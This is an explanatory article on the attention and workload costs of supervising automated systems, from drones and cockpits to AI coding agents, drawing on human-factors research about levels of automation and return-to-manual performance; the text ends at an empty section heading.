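# The attention and workload costs of supervising automated systems

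## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person, the supervisor, tells it what to do, watches it, checks its work and takes over when it fails. Pilots do this while the autopilot is flying, and so do the operators of power stations, chemical plants and undersea robots. Supervisory control is a subject in human factors, the study of how well equipment suits the people who use it. A central question is how much of the supervisor's attention this work takes.

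Better machines often demand less of their supervisors, but a machine that takes over more of a task can also leave its supervisor with harder work. In an invented example, an operator at a company that delivers parcels by drone flies a single drone by hand. This keeps the operator busy, but the operator always knows where the drone is and how it is handling. The company then gives the same person six drones that fly themselves. For most of the shift, none of them requires intervention. Then one loses power over a main road, and the operator, who has flown nothing by hand for months, has a few seconds to work out which drone it is, what its software has already tried and what can still be done. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, explains that by taking away the easy parts of a job, automation can make the difficult parts more difficult.

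### The supervisor's five functions

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets back a summary. In the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop itself by sensing the results of its actions and correcting them, while the supervisor gives only blanket authorisation and occasional adjustments. The broader definition also covers a computer that condenses raw data into a display, or expands a brief order into detailed actions, without immediate feedback.

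Supervisors may be unable to tell which kind of system they are supervising, because everything passes through the computer in both cases. If the drone operator orders a landing at a depot, the drone may detect obstacles on the pad and steer around them, or it may descend to stored coordinates without checking. The operator's screen could look the same either way, but somebody else needs to check the pad only in the second case.

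Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five successive functions. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop; the drone operator sets the day's routes and the maximum wind speed for flying. Teaching, or "instructing" in the 1984 report, means programming that plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching whether the automatic operation is satisfactory and making small adjustments, such as lowering the cruising height, while it continues. Intervening means interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand. Learning means using experience to improve the next plan.

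These functions happen on different timescales. The operator alternates between monitoring and adjusting within moments, gives new instructions some time after an intervention, and takes longest to work lessons into the plan. Much of the planning and learning can wait for a quiet hour, but the operator has to monitor the machine for as long as it runs and can't choose when an emergency will require intervention.

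How much a person monitors a system also depends on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real reliability. An operator who distrusts a reliable system may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand and will be more efficient that way. Complacency is the opposite error of checking a system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant.

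### Three limits on attention

People can attend closely to only a few things at a time, so a supervisor is always choosing what to look at. People tend to look where something stands out, where they expect new information and where it would matter, and they put off looking when it takes effort, such as opening another screen. Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that full access to information would solve this, since a supervisor may be unable to weigh every relevant factor even when all of them are displayed. Their ideal system would show only the information needed for a particular decision, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions that may need attention and suggestions for what to do. But such a system does part of the selecting, so a supervisor can easily miss whatever its designers left off the screen.

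Supervisors also have to divide their capacity between tasks, and how well they can do this depends on the tasks. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people draw on several partly separate pools of mental resources instead of one general supply. In this multiple-resource theory, the pools differ by sense (sight or hearing), by material (spatial or verbal) and by stage of work (perceiving and thinking, or responding). Two tasks interfere with each other more when they draw on the same pool than when they draw on different ones. The drone operator can probably follow a moving map while listening to a spoken weather report. If the same report appeared as text on a second screen, the two tasks would compete for the operator's eyes. Two hard tasks can still overwhelm a person even when one uses sight and the other hearing.

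People also become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline that researchers call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge held that even highly motivated people cannot sustain attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms should therefore monitor for unlikely faults, which leaves the question of who will notice when an alarm stops working.

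### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. It depends on the person as well as the task, so supervising the same drones takes up more of a trainee's capacity than a veteran's. Situation awareness is knowing the current state of a system, what it means and what will happen next. For example, an operator might see that a drone's battery is at 30 per cent, understand that this is too little for the current wind, and predict that the drone will not reach its depot. *Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation* instead divides situation awareness by subject, into awareness of space, systems and tasks. For a supervisor, system awareness includes knowing what the automation has already done.

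Workload and situation awareness do not always rise and fall together. Suppose a storm crosses the delivery area. In one design, the operator replans every route by hand. Workload is high, and so is situation awareness, because the operator has just thought through each drone's position, battery and destination. In a second design, the software reroutes all the drones silently. The operator has almost nothing to do, and little idea where the drones are now heading or which have used up their reserves. A third design sends the operator a message for every change of course, forty of them in ten minutes (again an illustrative figure). Workload is high and awareness is poor, because reading the messages leaves no time to work out the overall situation.

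So a low workload is not evidence that a supervisor understands what the system is doing. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that crews build awareness through active attention and inference, and that the effort of gaining and maintaining it should count as part of their workload. On that view, the operator of the silent design has a low workload only because they are not doing some of the work needed to stay aware.

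A good result can hide an operator's excessive workload or poor situation awareness for a long time. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) class workload and situation awareness as precursors of behaviour, meaning states that underlie what an operator does. They advise evaluators to measure such states as well as mission success, because success alone may not explain a performance problem or show what to improve.

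### Levels, stages and the degree of automation

The supervisor's work depends on what the machine does, and designers needed a way to describe that. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table below paraphrases the later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. The right-hand column applies each level to a drone with a failing battery, with illustrative figures.

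| Level | What the computer does | The drone with a failing battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds a landing site and flies there |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen lists all sites within range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends one site |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The drone diverts once the operator presses "approve" |
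| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone diverts after 20 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The drone diverts and the operator gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The drone diverts and the operator must ask to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The drone diverts and the software determines whether to send a notice |
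| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The drone diverts and accepts no orders |

Up to level 6, the steps on the scale mostly change who chooses and who starts the action. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always acts alone, and the steps change only what the supervisor is told. The demands on attention also change with the level. At level 5, the drone waits for its operator. At level 6, it waits 20 seconds and then acts, so an operator who is looking elsewhere has in effect agreed. At level 8, the operator has to think to ask what the drone did. Even level 3 has a drawback that is easy to miss, because the operator no longer sees the sites that the software dropped.

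The division of automation into ten levels is a matter of convenience. Gawron notes that some aircraft operators recognise only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods under the crew's guidance, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of the task are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four stages that can each be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Drone software might collect battery and wind readings, predict which drones will fall short, leave the operator to choose the landing site, and then fly there unaided. That design is highly automated at three stages and manual at one. The separation matters, in their view, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it,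 and the change differs from stage to stage.

To compare whole designs, researchers combine levels and stages into a degree of automation. With everything else equal, the degree rises when the machine works at a higher level within a stage, takes on a later stage, or takes on more stages. Software that predicts a battery failure and recommends a landing site therefore ranks above software that only makes the prediction. The ranking is ordinal, so it doesn't measure how far apart two designs are. Some pairs can't be ranked because there is no common unit for weighing a higher level at an earlier stage against reaching a later stage. For example, one program might do all of the analysis and never recommend anything, while another does only part of the analysis and then offers a short list of sites.

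### Mixed initiative

A fixed level of automation settles in advance who does what. In a design fixed at level 5, for example, the drone software always proposes an action and the operator always decides whether to approve it. Under mixed initiative, the division of work can change from one minute to the next, because either the person or the machine may start an action, ask a question or interrupt. The operator may send a drone home before the software has flagged a problem, the software may ask whether a parcel is urgent before it picks a landing site, and either may interrupt a plan that the other has begun.

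A machine that asks its supervisor questions only when it lacks something can save effort, but it also adds to the supervisor's workload. The supervisor does not choose when the questions come and has to keep track of who is doing what. Bainbridge, citing earlier work by Enstrom and Rouse on computers that relieve a busy operator, stressed that the person must know which tasks the computer is dealing with and how. Otherwise, the two have the same trouble as a human team in which nobody has settled who is responsible for what.

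### The work that automation leaves behind

Below level 10, all these schemes leave the person some work, and Bainbridge was concerned with what that work is. Designers may try to remove operators because they regard them as unreliable and inefficient, but designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators are also left with all the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of jobs with little to support the person doing them. In addition, operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

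Taking over from an automated system requires manual skills that fade without use, particularly the feel for how far to move a control and when. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but after months of only watching may overshoot and make the plant oscillate around its target. The operator may then be unable to tell whether a fault or clumsy handling is the cause, and correcting the oscillation adds to the workload. Since a take-over usually means that something has already gone wrong, Bainbridge argued that the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average when it happens.

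Diagnosis suffers as well. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits could not be expected to have. Diagnosis also depends on knowing what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to build up this picture. A supervisor who has just been called in by an alarm starts without it and has to base any quick decision on very little information.

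Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in monitoring, though it looks like the simpler duty. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to make sure that it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check each decision as it is made. The supervisor can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, there is little reason to rely on it to assess the results. Keeping a log does not force operators to pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can even conceal a failure by compensating for it. For example, a drone's autopilot might hold a steady course despite a weakening motor until it has no spare power left.

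How far the argument applies depends on the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown, which leaves the operator no emergency to take over. An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Slower failures give an operator who is in practice time to respond. That practice might come from a short period of manual control each shift or from a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems rarely need their operators and so give them the least practice, and Bainbridge suspected that these systems may need the greatest investment in training.

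## Counting the supervisory work each design creates

Before anyone builds a machine, its designer can estimate how much work it will create for its supervisor. One way is to draw up an attention budget, which lists everything the supervisor must do in an hour and how long each task will take.

The designer first writes down who performs each of the four stages of a particular task, from gathering information to carrying out the action. An entry such as "the software handles obstacles" is too vague, because the software might only detect a crane in the drone's path or might also pick a way round it. The designer then checks which duties the design leaves to the supervisor: instructing the machine, watching it, approving its proposals, checking its finished work, correcting it or taking over. For each of these, the designer estimates how often it comes up, how long it takes, and the reorientation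 time, which is how long the person needs to recover the context of a task after attending to something else. Reorientation is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens during it. An operator may spend 20 seconds working out which drone a message concerns and then take one second to press "approve".

The hourly cost of a design is then:

hourly cost = sum of f × (d + r) for every duty, plus W

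Here f is how many times an hour a duty comes up, d is how long it takes, and r is the reorientation time. W is the time in each hour that the supervisor must spend watching, whether or not anything happens. If the total exceeds 3,600 seconds, one person can't do the job.

### Five designs for one drone

Suppose one drone meets 12 route conflicts an hour, such as a crane or another aircraft in its path. The table shows how much supervisory work each of five ways of handling them creates. The figures are illustrative, and the durations include reorientation.

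| Design | The operator's work in an hour | Seconds | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator plans every detour | 12 × 60 s | 720 | 20% |
| The software proposes each detour and the operator approves it | 12 × 30 s | 360 | 10% |
| The software takes each detour unless the operator vetoes it | 12 × 25 s | 300 | 8% |
| The software flies alone and calls for help when it is stuck | 2 calls × 90 s + 12 scans × 5 s | 240 | 7% |
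| The software flies alone and the operator must catch any failure that it does not announce | Continuous watching | 3,600 | 100% |

Approval only halves the time the operator spends on planning, because the operator still has to look at the map to judge whether a detour is safe. The veto saves another five seconds per conflict because the operator doesn't have to respond to accept a detour. An operator could save far more time by ignoring the notices, but then nobody would be checking the detours.

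The approval figure also holds only if every proposal is good. If the operator rejects one in four, and the software tries again with the same chance of rejection each time, the operator reads an average of 16 proposals an hour and spends 480 seconds on them. If the operator rejects half, the average rises to 24 proposals and 720 seconds, which is as long as planning every detour by hand.

The drone may be running identical software in the last two rows, but the rows differ in who has to notice when it goes wrong without raising an alert. Giving the operator that duty multiplies the supervisory work by 15, so a highly automated design takes five times as much work as manual planning. A designer should ask about silent failures in every row, since a duty to catch them at once would fill the hour in any of these designs. The duty is easiest to forget in the most automated designs, because the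 operator has so little other work and no other task brings their eyes back to the drone.

Whether watching takes the whole hour depends on how long a failure can safely go unnoticed. If the operator has a minute, a five-second scan every minute is enough and takes 300 seconds an hour. If the operator has ten seconds, the scans take 1,800 seconds, and the gaps between them are too short for other work, so in practice the operator is watching all the time. The 12 scans in the help-call design are five minutes apart, so the operator would catch only about one in five faults that do their damage within a minute. A designer can reduce watching time, the largest part of the workload, by making failures slower to do harm, for example by having the drone hover when its sensors disagree.

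### Clumsy automation

An operator's hourly workload can fall while the busiest few minutes get harder. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 4 of the drone's 12 conflicts come during a five-minute storm. An operator who plans each detour by hand in 60 seconds is busy for 240 of the storm's 300 seconds. New software cuts each of the eight conflicts outside the storm to 10 seconds. During the storm, the operator has to enter the changing no-fly areas before the software can find a route, so each conflict takes 80 seconds. The hourly total drops from 720 seconds to 400, but the storm now requires 320 seconds of work in 300. A designer should therefore calculate the workload for the busiest period separately.

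Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, called this pattern "clumsy automation" in the late 1980s. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define it as technology that helps mostly in quiet, routine periods but creates or worsens bottlenecks in busy ones, when events set the pace. They studied the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route. Pilots enter the route in advance, which suits a long cruise, but air traffic controllers often change the plan during climb and descent, when the crew has the least time to enter a new one.

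Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. The replies included 54 reports of the computer rejecting an entry. Three versions of the software were in service, with slightly different input formats. These rejections often happened under time pressure and sometimes contributed to a breach of an assigned altitude. In another case, a controller suddenly told a crew on final descent to hold altitude and turn. The pilots could not get the system out of its approach mode, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. Because the survey asked for problems and most pilots did not answer, it is better evidence of the kinds of extra work that arise than of their frequency.

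Saving time on one duty may not reduce the work of another. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) cites a study of air traffic controllers who used software that helped them detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. The software did not reduce their workload in other demanding parts of the job, such as communicating and handing aircraft over.

*Workload in the Glass Cockpit* (Roscoe, 1992) also gives evidence against clumsy automation as a general rule. It covers pilots at Britannia Airways, where Roscoe was a medical consultant. Twelve pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale in the older Boeing 737-200 and then in the more automated 767, while an observer rated it separately and equipment recorded their heart rates. Most of the data came from take-offs, approaches and landings, where clumsy automation ought to be at its worst, yet workload was almost always noticeably lower in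 the 767. In later interviews, 32 of 37 pilots said that the 767 had often been more work at first, especially around departure, but this was unusual after about six months.

Wiener's three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, had a less favourable result, with about half of the pilots reporting that automation did not reduce their workload. Roscoe suspected that the wording of the questionnaire had influenced their answers, because it invited pilots to agree that there was "more to monitor now". In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener concluded that workload might go up or down, with less physical work and more planning, choosing and monitoring. The Britannia study was small, and Roscoe did not think its data supported firm conclusions, but it is still a reason to test a new design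 during busy periods before assuming that they will be worse.

Roscoe's findings also affect how a designer should fill in the budget. Automation that relieved the pilot flying the 767 could add work for the other pilot, who had to keep making selections on the flight director, so each crew member needs a separate budget. New operators also need their own budget. Pilots rated the workload of automatic landings below 2.5 on average, against about 3.5 for approaches and landings flown by hand. A second of watching may therefore take less effort than a second of manual control, but the person is equally unavailable for anything else.

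People also change their work to fit a clumsy system. In a group of heart-surgery operating rooms, staff adapted both a new computer system and their own tasks to keep up with the work, according to *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*. A workload estimate based on the manual may therefore be wrong within weeks, so somebody should time the job again as people actually do it.

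### Supervising coding agents

The list of duties depends on the kind of machine. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced software developers supervising coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a change to a program, run commands and edit files themselves. Each developer brought a real task, worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. From this, the researchers reworked Sheridan's five functions into seven stages:

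- **Plan:** the developer sets the goal, the limits and the test of success. A plan in ordinary language also serves as the agent's first instruction, so planning absorbs the initial teaching.
- **Monitor:** the developer follows the agent's reasoning and changes while it works.
- **Wait:** the developer leaves the agent running and does something else, such as starting another agent or watching YouTube.
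- **Review:** the developer inspects and tests the finished work.
- **Teach:** the developer tells the agent what to correct.
- **Manual Fix:** the developer makes the correction by hand, often because explaining it would take longer.
- **Update Assets:** the developer sometimes records lessons in files that will guide later agents.

Sheridan had included assessing results in monitoring, but these developers treated review as a separate job. After Teach, the agent works again and the developer has to review again, just as the drone operator has to read a second proposal after rejecting the first. Waiting frees the developer's time, but the developer has to reorient when returning to the task.

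Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to Reddit discussions. They selected 102 threads rich in accounts of supervision and marked 1,114 relevant quotations in an initial sample of 30. Of these, 366 concerned the Review stage and only 73 the Monitor stage. The counts reflect what people wrote about, not how many hours they spent. Still, checking plausibly matters more than watching here, because finished code can usually wait for a review, whereas a supervisor has to respond immediately to a drone heading for a crane.

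Many developers tried to shift the work elsewhere. Some wrote more detailed plans so that they could watch and correct less. Others had one agent review another's code, or turned a repeated instruction into an automatic check. All of these take time to set up, and that time should be counted too. If the drone operator spends an hour writing a rule that removes six approvals an hour, the rule saves 180 seconds an hour, so it takes 20 hours of flying to recover the time spent writing it (illustrative figures). Park and colleagues did not test whether heavier planning reduces later correction. They also showed the developers Sheridan's framework before asking for diagrams, which may have influenced how the developers divided up their work.

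### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a separate choice from the agent's capability. In their example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

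| Role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | Finds the reports and asks the agent for summaries |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Analyses the data while the agent reads reports |
| Consultant | Gives directions and preferences to an agent that leads the work | Says which literature deserves a closer look |
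| Approver | Deals with obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can only shut the agent down | Receives a finished report |

The user's workload does not necessarily fall with each row of this table. Feng and colleagues expect communication to be most frequent with a collaborator, so moving a user from operator to collaborator may replace some hands-on work with messages and reorientation. An approver is interrupted less often, but may start to approve requests without reading them. If the time budget allows 30 seconds for each approval but users take two seconds according to the log, they are probably not making the check that the design relies on. An observer has no scheduled tasks, but somebody has to know when to use the off-switch. Unless the agent works in a closed environment where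 its mistakes can do no harm, that could mean watching for a full hour.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find out how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The user logs every intervention. The log would give a designer realistic intervention frequencies for the budget, but it would not include the work of finding the remaining errors. An agent that meets a 90 per cent target alone would count as needing no user, although somebody may still have to find which tenth of its work is wrong.

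### When nobody can agree on the level

Writing down who does what looks a lot like assigning a level of automation, which researchers at the Halden reactor project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, found very difficult for realistic work. For a 1998 simulator experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six plant scenarios and classified them by level of automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes an attempt to verify those classifications from technical records.

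In a plant, many automatic devices work at once: controllers regulate temperature and pressure, interlocks block dangerous actions, and programs switch groups of components on or off in sequence. For each scenario, the researchers had counts and durations of this automatic activity and of the manual work that replaced it. They used these to calculate various indexes of the level of automation. One subtracted the number of manual replacements from the number of automatic activities, another did the same with durations, and others left out manual work. Depending on the index, the researchers could justify almost any level for a scenario, and they could not match the results to the experts' original classification. They concluded, in what they called a pessimistic interpretation, that in real life the level of automation cannot be separated from the task.

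Practitioners have had similar trouble with levels of automation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report by a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had dropped rigid definitions of levels. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the combinations cannot all be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes.

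This objection doesn't affect most of the procedure, which never uses a level. The designer has to know that the operator approves 12 detours an hour at 30 seconds each, and can check both figures with a stopwatch. The total is the same whether or not the drone is a "level 5" system. The Halden researchers also had counts and durations of manual work, and their trouble began when they tried to turn them into a rank. Describing who does each stage is still useful, provided that the designer describes one function at a time and doesn't average the functions into a score.

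The link between automation and task limits how far the results generalize. If the work changes with the scenario, the frequencies and durations change too, so a budget for calm weather is of little use in a storm. The designer also can't work out how many drones a person can supervise by dividing an hour by the minutes of attention each drone needs, since several may need attention at once. Jamieson and Skraaning also list design questions that research on levels of automation does not answer, such as whether one member of a crew should deal with the automation or all of them should share the job. An attention budget can't settle that either, but the designer can draw one up for each arrangement and see who would have too much to do.

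## Choosing how much of each step to automate

An attention budget shows how long each design will occupy its supervisor, but not how well the supervisor will do the work. Researchers have studied performance by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation. The most useful experiments also remove the automation to measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does the task after the automation stops working.

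### Early experiments

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and varied how much control people kept. After the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and these delays were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, as with the drone operator whose software silently reroutes the drones.

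Researchers often cite this experiment in favour of intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person partly involved. But according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the greatest loss occurred in a group whose expert system asked for consent. Pressing "approve" formally keeps a person involved, but it may not require much thought.

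Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a wider range of designs with 30 participants. They divided a task into watching, devising options, choosing one and carrying it out, and combined these into ten levels of automation. These levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's ten, and Endsley and Kaber use "supervisory control" as the name of only one level.

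| Level | Watching | Devising options | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
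| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Students watched coloured boxes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, earning points for each box they eliminated and losing points for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation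 three times and asked the student what was happening.

The best level depended on what the researchers measured. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they devised options with the computer. They let the fewest boxes through at levels 7 and 8. When the automation failed, they were slowest to recover at levels 3 and 8, where they had been lining up boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley argued that planning ahead drew attention away from what was happening at the time.

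The results at level 8 fit poorly with the idea that situation awareness explains how well people recover. Students at that level understood the state of the task better than those at most other levels, probably because they had fewer decisions to make, yet they were among the slowest to take over. The experiment was small for a comparison of ten designs. Three failures in ten minutes would also be extremely rare in real equipment, and the students had good reason to expect each new failure after the first.

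### Diagnosis, advice and action

Manzey and colleagues used a task closer to process control. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until something broke. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

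The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group had no help. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had an aid that also listed what to do. The fourth group's aid did both and also carried out the listed steps once the student confirmed them. Everyone worked by hand for a first block of 40 minutes. The aids were available for the next three blocks, and everyone worked by hand again in the fifth.

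While the aids worked, students using any of the three diagnosed about 100 per cent of faults correctly, against 91 per cent for the group without help. Students using the aid that also acted reported the biggest fall in workload and ordered the right repair in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for each of the other aids. Part of the gain in speed came from supervising less. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, but students with the most automated aid spent less time checking it than those who received only a diagnosis, and they skipped more of the checks on the most complex faults.

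Students who had received only a diagnosis, or a diagnosis and advice, had practised the manual work throughout, and in the final block they controlled the oxygen level better than at the start. Those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start. The difference was statistically significant, though Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. It did not extend to diagnosis, which all three groups did as well as before or better.

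The researchers also planted one wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block. Six of the 14 students with the diagnosis-only aid accepted it, as did seven with the advisory aid and five with the aid that acted. The differences among these three groups were not significant. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Giving people less automation thus preserved their manual skill but did not make them better at noticing a mistake. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so failing to check the readings was not the only problem.

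An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on essentially the same simulation, found the opposite for manual performance. After the aid failed completely, people performed better if it had previously acted unless they vetoed it than if it had only recommended actions. The veto group had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, perhaps because the aid always waited for a fixed period before acting. Manzey and colleagues note that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that designers should consider how much time people have for checking, as well as who takes the action.

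### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The idea behind it is that more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but make matters worse when it fails, because the operator has lost situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling a tree, which falls harder the higher it is.

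The experiments used very different measures, from seconds to percentages, and few reported how large their effects were, so the researchers compared ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom. They then ranked the designs again by their results, giving two designs the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They calculated the agreement between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and 0 if there is no overall relation.

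Manzey and colleagues' experiment, one of the 18, shows how this works. On return to manual control, the diagnosis-only and advisory groups shared a rank, and the group whose aid had acted ranked below both. Three designs make three pairs. One pair is tied and the other two run against the degree of automation, so:

tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

The 0 is the number of pairs in which more automation went with better performance, and the first 2 is the number in which it went with worse. Under the root, 3 is the number of pairs and 2 is the number that are not tied. The researchers then averaged tau across experiments:

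| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as the degree of automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better in 12, worse in 1, no relation in 3 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | Worse in 5, better in 1, little or no relation in 3 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | Lower in 6, higher in 2, no relation in 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Lower in 5, higher in 2, no relation in 4 |

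These averages show the order of the results but not the size of the differences between them. A one-second delay counts the same as a one-minute delay if both are statistically significant. Small experiments count as much as large ones, and when one misses a real difference, the result is counted as a tie. Because manual control has the lowest rank, some of the routine benefit comes from having any automation at all, which doesn't help a designer choose between two automated systems.

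The evidence that higher degrees of automation improve routine performance is fairly consistent, but the evidence on workload is mixed. Only half of the 12 experiments found lower workload at higher degrees of automation, and the average effect fell just short of statistical significance even in a one-sided test. Performance on a second task done at the same time, another measure of spare capacity, improved in three of eight experiments and showed no relation to the degree of automation in the other five.

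One of the two results in the other direction is also doubtful. The meta-analysis records a strong rise in workload (+.80) for Endsley and Kaber's experiment, but the experiment's abstract reports lower workload when the computer chose among the options. If that sign should be negative, the average changes from −.24 to about −.38. The average is a poor basis for deciding how many staff to employ, because one entry can change it this much. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation with 30 participants, also found that workload depended more on how long the automation was in use than on its level.

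### A boundary between analysing and choosing

The meta-analysis suggested that more automation becomes risky when the system goes beyond gathering or analysing information and also selects actions. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −.90. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions oneself maintains the awareness needed to take over. For the drone operator, the boundary would lie between software that predicts which drones will run short of power and software that recommends where they should land.

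The −.90 is weak support for this design rule, because only two of the six experiments have a result for return-to-manual performance, and the same three researchers carried out both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, manual performance did not suffer when the aid only gave advice, even though that was already past the proposed boundary. It suffered only when the aid also carried out the actions. Tau can't be used to tell where the loss began, because it would have been the same −.82 if the loss had appeared as soon as the aid gave advice.

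The evidence for this boundary is stronger when the machine gives wrong advice. In an experiment described by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Either aid helped pilots respond correctly more often when it was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater with the aid that also made recommendations. Pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

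Some evidence also supports leaving the final action to a person. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets in a flight task. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they controlled the weapon release than when the whole sequence was automatic.

### The dispute over nuclear operators

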